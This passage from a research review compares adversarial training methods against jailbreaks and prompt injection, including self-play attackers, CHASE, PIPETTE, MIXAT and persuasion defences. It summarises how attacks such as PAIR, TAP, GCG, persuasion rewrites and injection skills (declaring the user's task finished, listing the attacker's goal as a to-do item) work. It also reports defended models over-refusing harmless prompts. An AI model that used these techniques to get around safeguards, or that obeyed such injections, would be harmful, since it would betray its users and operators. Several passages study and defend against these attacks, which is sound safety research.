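The table also includes two changes to the method that are unrelated to adaptation. In one, the judge scored answers individually instead of comparing them. The other removed a technique that smooths training by generating examples from a running average of recent versions of each model. All the results are for Qwen2.5 7B.

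| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Full method | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker doesn't learn to jailbreak | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores answers individually | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| No averaging of recent versions | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

The defender trained against a learning attacker failed about half as often on WildJailbreak, and a third less often on DAN, as the one trained against a non-learning attacker. It did not score lower on the two tests of general ability that Paulus and colleagues report for both versions. But training against the non-learning attacker achieved 87% of the total reduction in failures on WildJailbreak, 82% on DAN and nearly all of it on HarmBench. The choice of judge and the averaging both made more difference than the attacker's learning.

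This should make us cautious about comparing published methods. A self-play method could easily beat a static one because its developers chose a better judge or a more stable training procedure.

The control is also limited to one model, and its seeds again come from WildJailbreak. Paulus and colleagues ran PAIR, GCG and TAP, a relative of PAIR that explores many rewrites in a branching search, against the fully trained defender. PAIR's success rate fell from 45.0% to 7.2%, TAP's from 48.8% to 10.0% and GCG's from 61.6% to 25.3%. Training with an attacker that learns might matter most against attacks that search at test time, but they did not include the version with the non-learning attacker in this comparison, so it can't show whether that is true.

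The full method also worked less evenly on Llama 3.1 8B. The DAN rate fell only from 49.3% to 42.0%, and the share of WildJailbreak's disguised harmless prompts that the model answered fell from 98.8% to 69.9%. On Qwen, that share fell only from 100% to 94.4%.

Training two models together can also help when neither is an attacker. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Waltz*, trained one model to answer users and another to give it feedback, a method they call WaltzRL. The second model checks whether an answer is unsafe or needlessly refuses, and suggests a revision. Its main reward is the improvement in the answer:

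reward = (score after feedback) − (score before feedback)

An answer scores 1 if it is safe and doesn't over-refuse, and 0 otherwise, so feedback earns a point for fixing a bad answer and loses a point for spoiling a good one. Unsafe answers on WildJailbreak fell from 39.0% to 4.6%, and over-refusals on another test, OR-Bench, fell from 45.3% to 9.9%.

WaltzRL trains two models that adapt to each other, but the user prompts come from a dataset and no attacker rewrites them. It therefore provides no evidence about adaptive attacks, though people sometimes group it with self-play methods. Both models also keep running after training, and an attacker has to get past both, so WaltzRL is hard to compare with training that has to protect a single model.

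### Learned attacks against saved PAIR attacks

*CHASE*, published in June 2026, asks whether the source of the attacks matters. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker against Llama 3.1 8B without showing it any jailbreaks. Its instructions only told it to rewrite a request while keeping the intent, so it had to discover for itself what worked. It wrote eight versions of each request, and training favoured the ones with the highest reward:

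*R* = (1 − *r*) · (*s* + *c*)/2 · *I*

Here *r* is 1 if the target refuses and 0 if it answers. The other terms range from 0 to 1 and measure how specific the answer is (*s*), how convincing it is (*c*), and how well it fulfils the original request (*I*).

Multiplying by *I* stops the attacker from getting a high reward with a harmless question. Suppose the attacker changes a request about making a weapon into one about the history of weapons and gets a detailed answer (*s* = *c* = 0.9). If the answer hardly serves the original purpose (*I* = 0.1), the reward is only 0.09. Adding the terms instead would have kept the reward high.

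The researchers then collected the attacks that had worked and trained the defender in two stages. The first used reinforcement learning on about 800 plain harmful requests and 800 successful attacks. Complying scored 0, and refusing scored between 0.55 and 1, depending on how well the defender explained its refusal and offered something constructive.

This kind of reinforcement learning compares several answers to the same prompt, and it makes no progress when they all get the same score. The model complied with all of these attacks before training and refused 48% of them after the first stage.

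For the second stage, the researchers sampled many answers to each attack and kept the best refusal. If none of the answers refused, they had another model write a refusal. They then fine-tuned the defender on these refusals, along with refusals of plain requests and helpful answers to ordinary questions.

The control went through the same two stages, but with saved PAIR attacks instead of learned ones. The researchers tested both defenders with five attacks on 200 harmful requests. PAP rewrites requests using persuasion techniques, and the translation attack puts them into languages such as Zulu. Each answer received a score from 0 to 1, with 0 for a refusal and higher scores for more specific and convincing harmful answers. The scores below are averages over the two sets of requests.

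| Attack | No extra training | Trained on saved PAIR attacks | Trained on learned attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| TAP | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| AutoDAN | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| PAP | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Translation | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.27 |

The average harm score fell by 43.2% for the defender trained on learned attacks and by 28.6% for the control, which was trained on PAIR attacks. These averages include PAIR itself, so they understate the difference in generalization. On the four attacks that neither defender had trained on, the score fell by about 51% and 9%, respectively.

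PAIR and TAP both adjust their prompts to the target's answers, so this study tests a control against adaptive attackers. TAP is the more useful test, since neither defender was trained on it. Training on the learned attacks gave much better protection against TAP, even though TAP is closely related to PAIR.

In the PAIR row, by contrast, training on a saved set of PAIR attacks protected the model very well against PAIR, even though PAIR could adapt to the defended model. A static dataset can therefore protect against an adaptive attacker if it covers that attacker's method.

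The defender trained on learned attacks did much worse against PAIR, and a standard test would have missed this. JailbreakBench's saved PAIR attacks all failed against it. When PAIR ran against it directly, the defender refused only 11% of the time on JailbreakBench requests, no better than before training. Its harm score fell only because its answers became less specific and convincing.

### Adaptation and variety

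The main result compares two defenders trained on fixed sets of attacks, so it doesn't compare adaptive with static training. One set came from an attacker that learned against the original model and did not adapt to the defender during training. The researchers saved its successful attacks and trained the defender on them, much as they did with the PAIR attacks.

The two sets also differ in several ways, so the control can show that the choice of attacks matters but not which difference is responsible. The attacker optimized the learned attacks against this model, and they may also be more varied or happen to resemble the test attacks. *CHASE* reports that the attacker settled on fictional and role-play framings, which are common in other jailbreaks too.

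A study that wanted to separate adaptation from variety would need four versions of the same model.

| | One attack family | Several attack families |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks saved before training | A set of PAIR attacks | An equally large set from many methods |
| Attacker adapts during training | PAIR, rerun against each new version | An attacker that keeps learning and uses many methods |

Comparing the columns would show the effect of variety, and comparing the rows would show the effect of adaptation. The control in *CHASE* fits the top-left cell, and the main defender fits the top-right one if the learned attacks really are varied. Comparing these two gives no evidence about the bottom row. Comparing the top-left cell with the bottom-right one would show that something helped, but not whether it was variety or adaptation.

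The researchers later adapted the attacker. In a second cycle, they trained it against the new defender and used its successful attacks to train the defender again. They then ran a third cycle in the same way. The average harm score on the five test attacks was 66.1% below the original after two cycles and 76.0% below it after three. PAIR's average score also fell, from 0.51 after the first cycle to 0.25 after the third.

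These gains are encouraging, but no control received two extra cycles of training on saved attacks, so some of the improvement might have come from more examples and more refusal training.

The attacker's results also depend on the metric. Averaged over the two sets of requests, its success rate rose from 51% in the first cycle to 76% in the third, but the average harm score of the answers it obtained fell from 0.47 to 0.22. The defender gave in more often but revealed less that was useful, so it would appear to be losing if we looked only at attack success rates.

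### The cost of learning from fictional attacks

After the first cycle, the *CHASE* defender answered all 100 ordinary questions in one test but only 44.4% of XSTest's harmless prompts. It answered 76% of the XSTest prompts asking for definitions but 8% of those set in harmless contexts such as games and stories. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, fell from 7.42 to 5.50, with most of the loss in subjects such as mathematics and science.

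The researchers argue that refusing fictional requests is an acceptable tradeoff because so many jailbreaks use fiction. That may suit some applications, but these refusals weaken the claim that the defender recognizes harmful intent. A model that had simply learned to refuse fictional requests would also resist many of the test attacks, and it would fail on XSTest in the same way. The researchers report no XSTest score for the PAIR control, so we can't tell how much of the difference between the two defenders came from general caution.

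The choice of harmless examples probably contributed to the problem. In *CHASE*, the attacker disguised only harmful requests, and the harmless examples were ordinary questions, so fiction was a good sign of an attack in the training data. Liu and colleagues' attacker disguises harmless requests too. Their Llama 3.1 8B, the same base model, still answered 94.9% of XSTest's harmless prompts after self-play with ordinary examples. The two studies differ in other ways, but we would expect this result if disguised harmless prompts teach a model to ignore the disguise.

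### The comparisons side by side

The table gives one main result from each study. For Liu and colleagues, it uses the versions trained with ordinary examples.

| Study | Model | Control | Test attacks | Control's result | Result with learning attacker | Cost with learning attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen2.5 14B | Same reinforcement learning on fixed prompts | WildJailbreak; DAN | 50.5%; 10.4% succeed | 37.2%; 10.6% succeed | Answers 96.9% of disguised harmless prompts (control: 98.8%) |
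| Paulus and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | Attacker that doesn't learn to jailbreak | WildJailbreak; DAN | 16.6%; 15.0% succeed | 8.5%; 10.3% succeed | Answers 94.4% of disguised harmless prompts (untrained: 100%) |
| *CHASE*, first cycle | Llama 3.1 8B | Same training on saved PAIR attacks | TAP, AutoDAN, PAP and translation | Harm score falls 9% | Harm score falls 51% | Answers 44.4% of XSTest's harmless prompts; MT-Bench falls from 7.42 to 5.50 |

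Figures in different rows aren't comparable because the judges and tests differ. Each row's comparison with its control also tests something slightly different. Liu and colleagues test the combined effect of an attacker, disguised prompts and extra examples. Paulus and colleagues test whether the attacker needs to learn, and *CHASE* tests which saved attacks make better training data.

None of the three studies trained a new attacker against each finished defender, including the control. BCT and OPCT, two static methods, had looked about equally good against saved attacks but got different results on that test. It could also show that training against a learning attacker protects a model in ways that saved attacks don't reveal, or that a well-designed static method works just as well.

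## Variety, number and form of the attacks used in training

An attacker that keeps learning often produces a wider range of attacks than a saved list contains, and the evidence suggests that this variety explains a good deal of the gains that researchers credit to adaptation. Adding thousands of attacks of a familiar kind can help very little, but including a small share of a different kind can help a lot. Adaptation still seems to matter. In one experiment that kept the kinds of attack the same, models were about twice as vulnerable when the trainers computed all the attacks before training instead of updating them as training went on.

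### A larger collection that protected less

In *PIPETTE* (2026), He, Wang and colleagues compared two automated attackers that write prompt injections, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Each is a language model that learns by trial and error which injections make an agent carry out the attacker's instruction. The researchers ran both against the same undefended agents on 560 simulated tasks, saved every injection that worked, and trained the agents on each attacker's collection.

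They then tested the trained agents on 40 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. All 40 were hard cases in which fixed attacks had already succeeded against an undefended model. The test used three attacks. ChatInject uses fixed injections that imitate the formatting between messages in a chat. TAP and a genetic search rewrite an injection up to about 250 times per task in response to what the agent does. The table gives the number of tasks on which the most successful of the three attacks worked.

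| Agent and training method | RL-Hammer attacks saved | Tasks hijacked | PISmith attacks saved | Tasks hijacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, reinforcement learning | 4,282 | 11 of 40 | 7,132 | 19 of 40 |
| Qwen3 4B, fine-tuning | 4,282 | 6 of 40 | 7,132 | 5 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 1,671 | 10 of 40 | 1,783 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning | 1,671 | 6 of 40 | 1,783 | 8 of 40 |

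The larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four setups, but only the first difference is large. The others amount to one or two tasks, and the two Llama collections are almost the same size. The results are good evidence that training on more attacks can fail to help, but weak evidence that it does harm. Fine-tuning also made the agents less capable, which may partly explain the low counts afterwards, because an agent that does less is harder to hijack. Without any attack, Llama's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell from 40% to about 16%.

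PISmith had looked like the better attacker because it beat the undefended Qwen agent on 69% of the training tasks, compared with 33% for RL-Hammer. He et al. suspect it did this by applying a few techniques to more tasks. Both attackers included some encouragement to vary their output, but it applied to wording, so RL-Hammer, for instance, could satisfy it by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

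According to *AutoPI* (2026), most earlier automated attackers for prompt injection optimized for success without explicitly optimizing for variety. Google's pipeline for Gemini 4 does reward new manipulation techniques, but Google has not published how many techniques the pipeline covers.

### Breaking attacks into reusable skills

Measuring variety properly requires counting techniques instead of wordings. Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) propose a way to do this for jailbreaks in *Adversarial Déjà Vu*. They hypothesize that new jailbreaks are mostly recombinations of skills from earlier ones. They used an automated pipeline to extract skills from 32 attack papers published over two years, then compressed these skills into a short dictionary.

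He and colleagues adapted the method to prompt injection. It has four steps:

1. A language model reads a successful attack and describes each technique in it, leaving out details such as account numbers.
2. An embedding model turns each description into a vector **x**, a list of numbers that is similar for descriptions with similar meanings.
3. An algorithm looks for a small set of shared vectors **d**₁, …, **d**_K that can rebuild every description from just a few of them.
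4. A language model gives each shared vector a name, a definition and an example.

The third step minimizes the following quantity, summed over all the descriptions:

½ ‖**x** − Σ γₖ**d**ₖ‖² + α Σ |γₖ|

The first term is small when the weighted sum of shared vectors is close to the description. The second term penalizes large weights γₖ, which pushes most of them to zero, so each description ends up as a mixture of a few skills. He and colleagues used 32 skills, including announcing that the user's task is finished and the agent should reset its instructions, and presenting the attacker's goal as an item on a to-do list.

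A model can then score, from 0 to 1, how well the dictionary explains an attack that wasn't used to build it. Dabas and colleagues found that a few earlier skills explained unseen jailbreaks well, and that the explanations improved as the dictionary covered more skills. To check whether RL-Hammer and PISmith kept finding new techniques, He and colleagues used the same score. As RL-Hammer's collection grew, its score on ChatInject levelled off at about 0.20 for Qwen and 0.35 for Llama. PISmith's score stopped improving after the first 50 of 250 training steps. Most of the later attacks therefore seem to have added little new.

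Dabas and colleagues used the dictionary for training by generating prompts that combine several skills. Combinations matter because, as described earlier, a model can resist two techniques separately and fail when an attacker uses both. A dictionary of 32 skills allows 496 pairs and 4,960 groups of three. Dabas and colleagues report that training on varied combinations made models substantially more robust to unseen attacks, including attacks spread over several messages, with little over-refusal. They also report that covering more skills was key and that adding data alone was not enough.

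The hypothesis is informative only if the skills are specific, because a skill as broad as "hide the purpose of the request" would explain almost any jailbreak. The most convincing test would fix the dictionary before the test attacks appear, though a later paper may still reuse an older method under a new name. The grading is another weak point because He and colleagues did not check their grader's scores against human judgments. Researchers may also be able to explain an attack in hindsight without being able to train a model to resist it.

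### An attacker rewarded for new techniques

He and colleagues' own attacker gets a reward for success, a small one for following the required format, and a third for novelty:

novelty reward = success × (1 − *E*)

Success is 1 if the agent obeys the injection and 0 otherwise, and *E* measures how well the current dictionary explains the attack. A successful attack with *E* = 0.2 earns 0.8, and one that the dictionary fully explains earns nothing extra. A failed attack also earns nothing, so the attacker can't get the reward by writing gibberish.

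The researchers rebuilt the dictionary every 25 steps, adding techniques from attacks that it explained poorly. They kept the old techniques, which removed the incentive to return to them. The attacker's collection eventually explained ChatInject much better than the others did, scoring about 0.60 for Qwen and 0.77 for Llama.

It also produced better defences. After reinforcement learning on this collection, the most successful test attack hijacked 8 of the 40 tasks on Qwen and 4 on Llama. After fine-tuning, it hijacked 1 on Qwen and 2 on Llama. Those are the lowest figures in all four setups.

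But this collection was also the largest, with 8,299 attacks on Qwen and 2,112 on Llama. The new attacker practised on 12 tasks at each step, compared with four for RL-Hammer and PISmith, so it may also have seen more varied situations. PISmith's results show that a large collection isn't enough, but measuring how much the variety of techniques contributed would require comparing equally large collections from the same tasks.

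The result does bear on adaptation. The attacker learned against the original agent in a single pass, and nobody ran it again after the agent was trained. The agent therefore learned to defend itself from a saved set of attacks, much as in the first cycle of *CHASE*. He and colleagues acknowledge that a single pass can't reveal weaknesses that appear only in the trained agent.

### Checking each action against the user's request

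An agent can't deal with a prompt injection simply by refusing, because it usually needs the rest of the email or web page to finish the user's task. He et al. therefore combined their attacks with a three-part training method.

The basic reward is 1 if the agent finishes the user's task without obeying the injection, and 0 otherwise. The agent also learns to reason through two checks before it acts. It looks through the material it has just read for instructions or attempts to redirect it, and it confirms that every planned action serves a goal the user authorized. For example, an email can supply the details of a payment the user asked for, but it can't authorize a new payment. A separate model grades the agent on whether it made these checks.

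The last part gives feedback on individual tokens. During training, the researchers know exactly which text is the injection. They compute the probability of each token *y* after telling the agent to ignore that text, and again after telling it to follow that text:

token reward = log [ π(*y* | told to ignore) / π(*y* | told to follow) ]

Suppose the token that starts a bank transfer has a probability of 2% under the instruction to ignore the injection and 60% under the instruction to follow it. Its reward is log(0.02/0.6), or about −3.4, so training makes the transfer less likely. The method caps the size of each reward so that single tokens don't dominate training.

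The table shows what each part contributed for Qwen3 4B. ChatInject supplied the attacks.

| Training | Injections obeyed | User's task finished under attack | User's task finished without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 31.9% | 61.9% |
| Basic reward | 3.6% | 45.5% | 59.8% |
| Basic reward and checks | 2.4% | 56.9% | 60.8% |
| All three parts | 1.4% | 58.1% | 65.0% |

The basic reward and the varied attacks provided nearly all the protection here. The checks and the token reward mainly helped the agent finish its work.

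He and colleagues then compared the full method with two other trained defences. MetaSecAlign trains on ready-made injections, and SecOPD trains an agent to imitate a copy of itself that doesn't see the injection. The fixed-attack column gives the average over five attacks on 420 tasks. The other columns give the share of the 40 hard tasks on which a search succeeded at least once.

| Agent | Defence | Fixed attacks | TAP | Genetic search |
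|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 13.5% | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MetaSecAlign | 0.8% | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PIPETTE | 0.4% | 0.0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | None | 17.7% | 40.0% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | SecOPD | 0.5% | 15.0% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | PIPETTE | 0.5% | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Developer's own training | 47.3% | 50.0% | 92.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | PIPETTE | 2.2% | 5.0% | 10.0% |

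On Llama and Qwen, the trained defences perform almost equally well against the fixed attacks but differ more against the searches, especially on Qwen. PIPETTE only slightly reduced the share of the user's tasks that the Qwen agent finished without an attack, from 93.8% to 92.8%, while SecOPD reduced it to 84.5%.

These failure rates are low, but the searches were fairly weak. The model that rewrote the injections has only 4 billion parameters, and it beat even the undefended Llama agent on just 17.5% of tasks. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks succeeded against MetaSecAlign 96% of the time, though in a different test. A stronger attacker would probably get past PIPETTE more often. The training and test tasks also share some tools and some of the attacker's goals, such as sending money to a particular account.

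### Attacks that are not made of words

The methods described so far train on text attacks, which are slow to find because an attacker has to try one wording after another. Other methods attack the numbers inside the model. Continuous adversarial training, which Xhonneux and colleagues introduced in 2024, follows gradients to smoothly adjust the embeddings of a prompt's tokens, much as PGD adjusts pixels. It looks for a small change that makes a harmful answer likely, then trains the model to refuse anyway. Latent adversarial training does the same with activations in later layers.

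The search runs against the current model throughout training, so the attacks adapt as the model changes. The search is also cheap. *MIXAT* (2025) estimates that training a model with 7 billion parameters costs about $20 with continuous attacks and $8 with latent ones, compared with $192 for R2D2, which searches for GCG suffixes. But the altered embeddings usually don't correspond to any real text. They also start from the original request, and a small change may not bring them close to those of the same request told as a story.

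A related method is based on how jailbreaks change a model's activations. In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) took three models and subtracted each one's average activations on harmless requests from its average activations on harmful ones. The result is a direction **r**, known as the refusal feature. Successful attacks from GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and a set of human-written jailbreaks all shifted the activations of harmful requests in roughly the opposite direction to **r**, making them more like those of harmless requests. When the researchers reset the activations along **r** to their usual level for harmful requests, the attacks almost stopped working.

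Their training method removes this signal and teaches the model to refuse without it. It replaces an activation **h** with

**h**′ = **h** − **r̂**(**r̂** · **h**) + **r̄**

where **r̂** is **r** scaled to length 1, and **r̄** is the average amount of the signal in harmless requests. The researchers recompute **r** as the model changes, so the simulated attack stays current without a search. They report that this made all three models more robust to a range of attacks and preserved their general abilities.

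If very different jailbreaks work through one internal change, simulating that change could replace collecting examples of each attack family. But Yu and colleagues established the pattern with four known kinds of attack, and another kind might work differently. It is also unclear whether a model relies on other evidence of harm or on surface cues once the signal is gone. *Steering Beyond the Support* takes the idea further by simulating the activations of jailbroken models without any examples of jailbreaks.

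### Sampling new harmful prompts

Hu and colleagues distinguish between searching hard around each training prompt and having training prompts that represent what people write. Their distributional adversarial training does both. It uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage. They give the model the start of a harmful answer, and it fills in prompts that could have led to that answer.

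The researchers generated 1,000 prompts for each of 100 harmful requests and kept the 16 that worked best on the model they wanted to protect. They then trained the model on these prompts while perturbing the embeddings. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B on 100 new requests. Best-of-N makes small random changes to a request until one version works, and Inpainting uses prompts from the diffusion model. The attack columns give the share of requests on which an attack succeeded at least once.

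| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any attack | XSTest's harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| Perturbed embeddings | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| New prompts | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| New prompts with perturbed embeddings | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

Training with perturbations alone or new prompts alone left the model vulnerable to at least one attack on 88% of requests. The two methods protected against different attacks, and using both reduced that share to 36%.

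This result is weaker evidence for variety than it appears, because the Inpainting attack uses the same method that generated the training prompts. Only the requests in the test were new. On the other attacks in the table, the combined method did about as well as perturbed embeddings alone. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* later retested the combined method and found that at least one attack succeeded on 47% of requests for Llama and 44% for Qwen2.5 14B, up from the 36% and 18% that Hu and colleagues had reported. Most of the difference came from PAIR, an attack the method had not trained on. The retest used a stronger version of PAIR, which succeeded on 38% of requests for Llama and 35% for Qwen, compared with 8% and 0% in the original tests.

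Hu and colleagues also varied the number and quality of the training prompts for Llama. The Inpainting attack succeeded on 54% of requests after training with one effective prompt per request, and on 22% after training with 16. It succeeded on 61% after training with the 16 least effective prompts, so one effective prompt was at least as useful as those 16.

They take this as evidence that training prompts must come from the region where real harmful prompts lie. A simpler explanation is that a model has little to learn from attacks it already resists. That would also explain part of the advantage of adaptive attackers, since these attackers keep finding prompts that work on the current model.

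### Combining rewritten requests with perturbations

*MIXAT* provides a cleaner test against attack families not used in training. It trains on requests rewritten with PAP's 40 persuasion techniques and perturbs the embeddings of the rewritten text, so the search for a perturbation starts from an already disguised prompt. In half the training batches, it perturbs the embeddings of plain requests instead. The table compares this with simpler versions on Llama 3 8B, using 40 harmful requests. PAIR, GCG and the human-written jailbreaks are held out from training.

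| Training | PAIR | GCG | Human-written jailbreaks | Any attack | XSTest's harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 67.5% | 47.5% | 82.5% | 90.0% | 98.0% |
| Perturbed embeddings | 70.0% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 82.5% | 48.4% |
| Rewritten requests | 22.5% | 52.5% | 40.0% | 70.0% | 84.4% |
| Both, in separate batches | 25.0% | 20.0% | 0.0% | 37.5% | 32.8% |
| Perturbations of rewritten requests | 2.5% | 22.5% | 0.0% | 25.0% | 40.0% |

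The "any attack" column covers all seven tests in the study, including plain requests and PAP. Training on perturbed embeddings alone gave no protection against PAIR, and training on rewritten requests alone gave none against GCG. Training on both, even in separate batches, roughly halved the share of requests that at least one attack could break, compared with training on either alone. Applying the perturbations to the rewritten requests gave the lowest share.

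Including some rewritten text mattered much more than the amount. On another model, Zephyr 7B, at least one attack broke 75% of requests after a short run on perturbed plain requests. When 10% of the batches used rewritten requests, this fell to 22.5%. Larger shares gave rates between 5% and 20%, with no clear trend. Adding a few GCG suffixes to the standard version reduced the rate further, from 15% to 7.5% on Zephyr and from 25% to 15% on Llama, but increased Zephyr's training time from about two hours to 16.

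In the adaptation experiment mentioned at the start of this section, also from *MIXAT*, the researchers generated all the training attacks against the original model and left them unchanged. After this training, 25% of requests on Zephyr and 52.5% on Llama were broken by at least one attack, compared with 12.5% and 25% when the researchers updated the attacks as the model changed. Both versions used the same persuasion techniques, so greater variety of technique can't explain the difference.

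The gap is only five of 40 requests on Zephyr, though it is 11 on Llama. Another model produced the rewritten text, so the updating presumably affected mainly the perturbations. These could plausibly go out of date quickly, because a small change that exploits one version of a model may not work on the next. A persuasive story doesn't depend on the exact parameters in the same way, so adaptation might matter less for attacks in ordinary language. Paulus and colleagues' control, in which the attacker kept writing but didn't learn, fits that reading because it gave most of the protection of the full method.

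### Learning from answers written under attack

*Adversarial Self-Distillation* returns to text attacks and changes what the model learns from them. The model answers an attacked prompt. A frozen copy of the model sees the request without the attack, plus the answer so far, and computes probabilities for the next token. If a judge considers the answer harmful, training moves the model's probabilities towards the copy's.

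Han and colleagues' OPCT, described earlier, also uses a frozen copy this way, but with a fixed set of prompts. In the study discussed here, the researchers instead repeat the attacks after each round of training, using GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN, Best-of-N and Inpainting. On Qwen2.5 14B, the first search produced 5,784 usable attacks covering 99 of 100 requests. After four rounds, a search of about the same size found 11 attacks covering nine requests.

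The next table gives the share of 100 new requests that any attack could break.

| Model | Training | Any attack | XSTest's harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | No extra training | 100% | 84.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Distributional adversarial training | 44% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Adversarial self-distillation | 14% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | No extra training | 100% | 80.0% |
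| Llama 3 8B | Distributional adversarial training | 47% | 42.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | Latent adversarial training | 96% | 52.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | Adversarial self-distillation | 8% | 44.0% |

These are very low failure rates for tests that include searches against the finished model, but the test used the same attack families as the training, so it doesn't show how often the models would fail against a new family. The Llama result comes from round 7 of 10, which the researchers chose because it had the lowest failure rate on this test. The rate was 14% after round 9 and 16% after round 10. The researchers had no control with a fixed set of attacks, and acknowledge that they would need one to attribute the improvement to the repeated searches.

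The two methods taught Qwen to refuse in different ways. The researchers collected 100,000 answers to plain harmful requests. After distributional training, 99.7% of the answers were identical, while after self-distillation almost every answer was different. When they wrote the first eight tokens of a harmful answer for each model, the model with distributional training mostly repeated text in loops or stopped, while the self-distilled model often still refused or changed course. But on Llama, distributional training led to more explicit refusals in this test (16% compared with 6%), so self-distillation's advantage isn't consistent.

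### How much the protection costs

As described earlier, latent adversarial training left Llama 3.1 8B refusing nearly all of XSTest's harmless prompts in Liu and colleagues' tests. Three other studies tested the method on Llama 3 8B and found much smaller drops in compliance with harmless prompts.

| Study | Model | Before | After latent training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 92.4% | 0.4% |
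| *MIXAT* | Llama 3 8B | 98.0% | 63.6% |
| Hu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 66.0% | 44.4% |
| *Adversarial Self-Distillation* | Llama 3 8B | 80.0% | 52.8% |

The near-total refusal therefore seems specific to one trained model, not typical of the method. A loss of 20 to 35 percentage points is still serious. Before training, the same Llama 3 model scored anywhere from 66% to 98% on XSTest depending on how the study counted refusals, so scores from different studies shouldn't be compared directly.

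Even within one study, small differences can be misleading. *MIXAT* trained Zephyr three times with different random seeds. The three models were equally robust, since at least one attack worked for 12.5% of the requests on each, but they answered 88.4%, 74.0% and 62.8% of XSTest's harmless prompts. Most studies in this area train each version once.

The refusals after self-distillation suggest that the model relied partly on surface cues. Qwen's refusal rate rose from 8% to 68% on harmless prompts containing words with a second, violent meaning, and from 4% to 64% on figurative language. In one case, the model wrote that terminating a Python process was inappropriate, then gave the commands for doing so.

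*Adversarial Self-Distillation* includes a second loss that keeps the model's answers to ordinary prompts close to those of the frozen copy. After one round of training, Llama answered 75.6% of XSTest's harmless prompts with this loss and none without it. For the main Llama run, the researchers also replaced half of the ordinary prompts with harmless ones that look harmful, but compliance still fell to 44.0% by round 7.

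## Persuasion and long conversations

Training on single messages gives a model only partial protection against someone who argues, flatters or leads up to a harmful request over many messages. Resistance to one tactic sometimes carries over to another, but developers can't rely on this, and some apparent resistance is stubbornness. Most training against social pressure has used saved conversations, so we know more about which conversations to save than about what training against an adaptive attacker would add.

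### Persuasion tactics

Zeng, Lin and colleagues introduced the PAP attack, which several of the earlier comparisons used, in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (2024). They listed 40 persuasion techniques from social science, fine-tuned a model to rewrite harmful requests with each one, and sent 33,600 rewrites of 42 requests to GPT-3.5. Logical appeals and endorsements from authorities were among the most effective techniques, while threats generally did poorly. Logical appeals worked better on requests for unlicensed legal advice than on requests about political campaigning, and negative emotional appeals showed the opposite pattern. *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) adds that different persuasive principles work on different models. A developer therefore can't find the few most dangerous techniques in one test and train only against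 those.

In a second test, the attacker went through all 40 techniques up to ten times for each of 50 requests. At least one attempt worked for 92% of requests to GPT-4 and Llama 2 7B, and for 94% of those to GPT-3.5. No attempt worked on two early Claude models in a shorter version of the test.

Zeng and colleagues also built defences against persuasion, none of which retrains the target model. One is a system prompt telling the model that it is not easily persuaded. The others summarize each prompt and pass on only the core request. The summarizer is either GPT-4 or a smaller model trained on persuasive prompts paired with plain versions of the same requests. The attack columns below give the share of requests on which each attack succeeded against GPT-3.5, and the last column gives the effect on GPT-4's score in general conversation.

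| Defence | Persuasion | PAIR | GCG | Conversation score (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 42% | 86% | 8.97 |
| System prompt | 12% | 0% | 0% | 8.85 |
| Summary by GPT-4 | 42% | 8% | 8% | 6.51 |
| Summary by trained model | 4% | 6% | 8% | 6.65 |

Defences built against persuasion also stopped two attacks that work differently. Zeng and colleagues suggest that all jailbreaks may be a kind of persuasion. A simpler explanation for the summarizers is that they remove whatever surrounds the request, whether a sad story or a gibberish suffix, and the model then refuses the plain request as usual. The system prompt may just have made the model more cautious, which a general conversation score wouldn't necessarily reveal. Because the trained summarizer was tested on the same set of techniques it learned from, its 4% doesn't show how well it would handle a persuasion technique it had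 never seen.

Retraining the model itself gave narrower protection in the *MIXAT* experiments described earlier. Training on persuasive rewrites alone helped against PAIR but not GCG.

### Why stubbornness is not robustness

Persuasion isn't always an attack. A user may be correcting a mistake, or explaining a purpose that makes an odd request reasonable. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, therefore trained models to do two things at once: hold out against bad arguments and give way to good ones. They used trivia questions, where it is easy to check who is right. Their method, persuasion-balanced training, has four steps:

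1. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, answer a question separately and then discuss it, for at most four turns in total.
2. When it is a model's turn to persuade, it writes separate replies that rely on logic, emotion or credibility. When it is a model's turn to listen, it writes an accepting reply and a resistant one. The replies branch into a tree of possible conversations.
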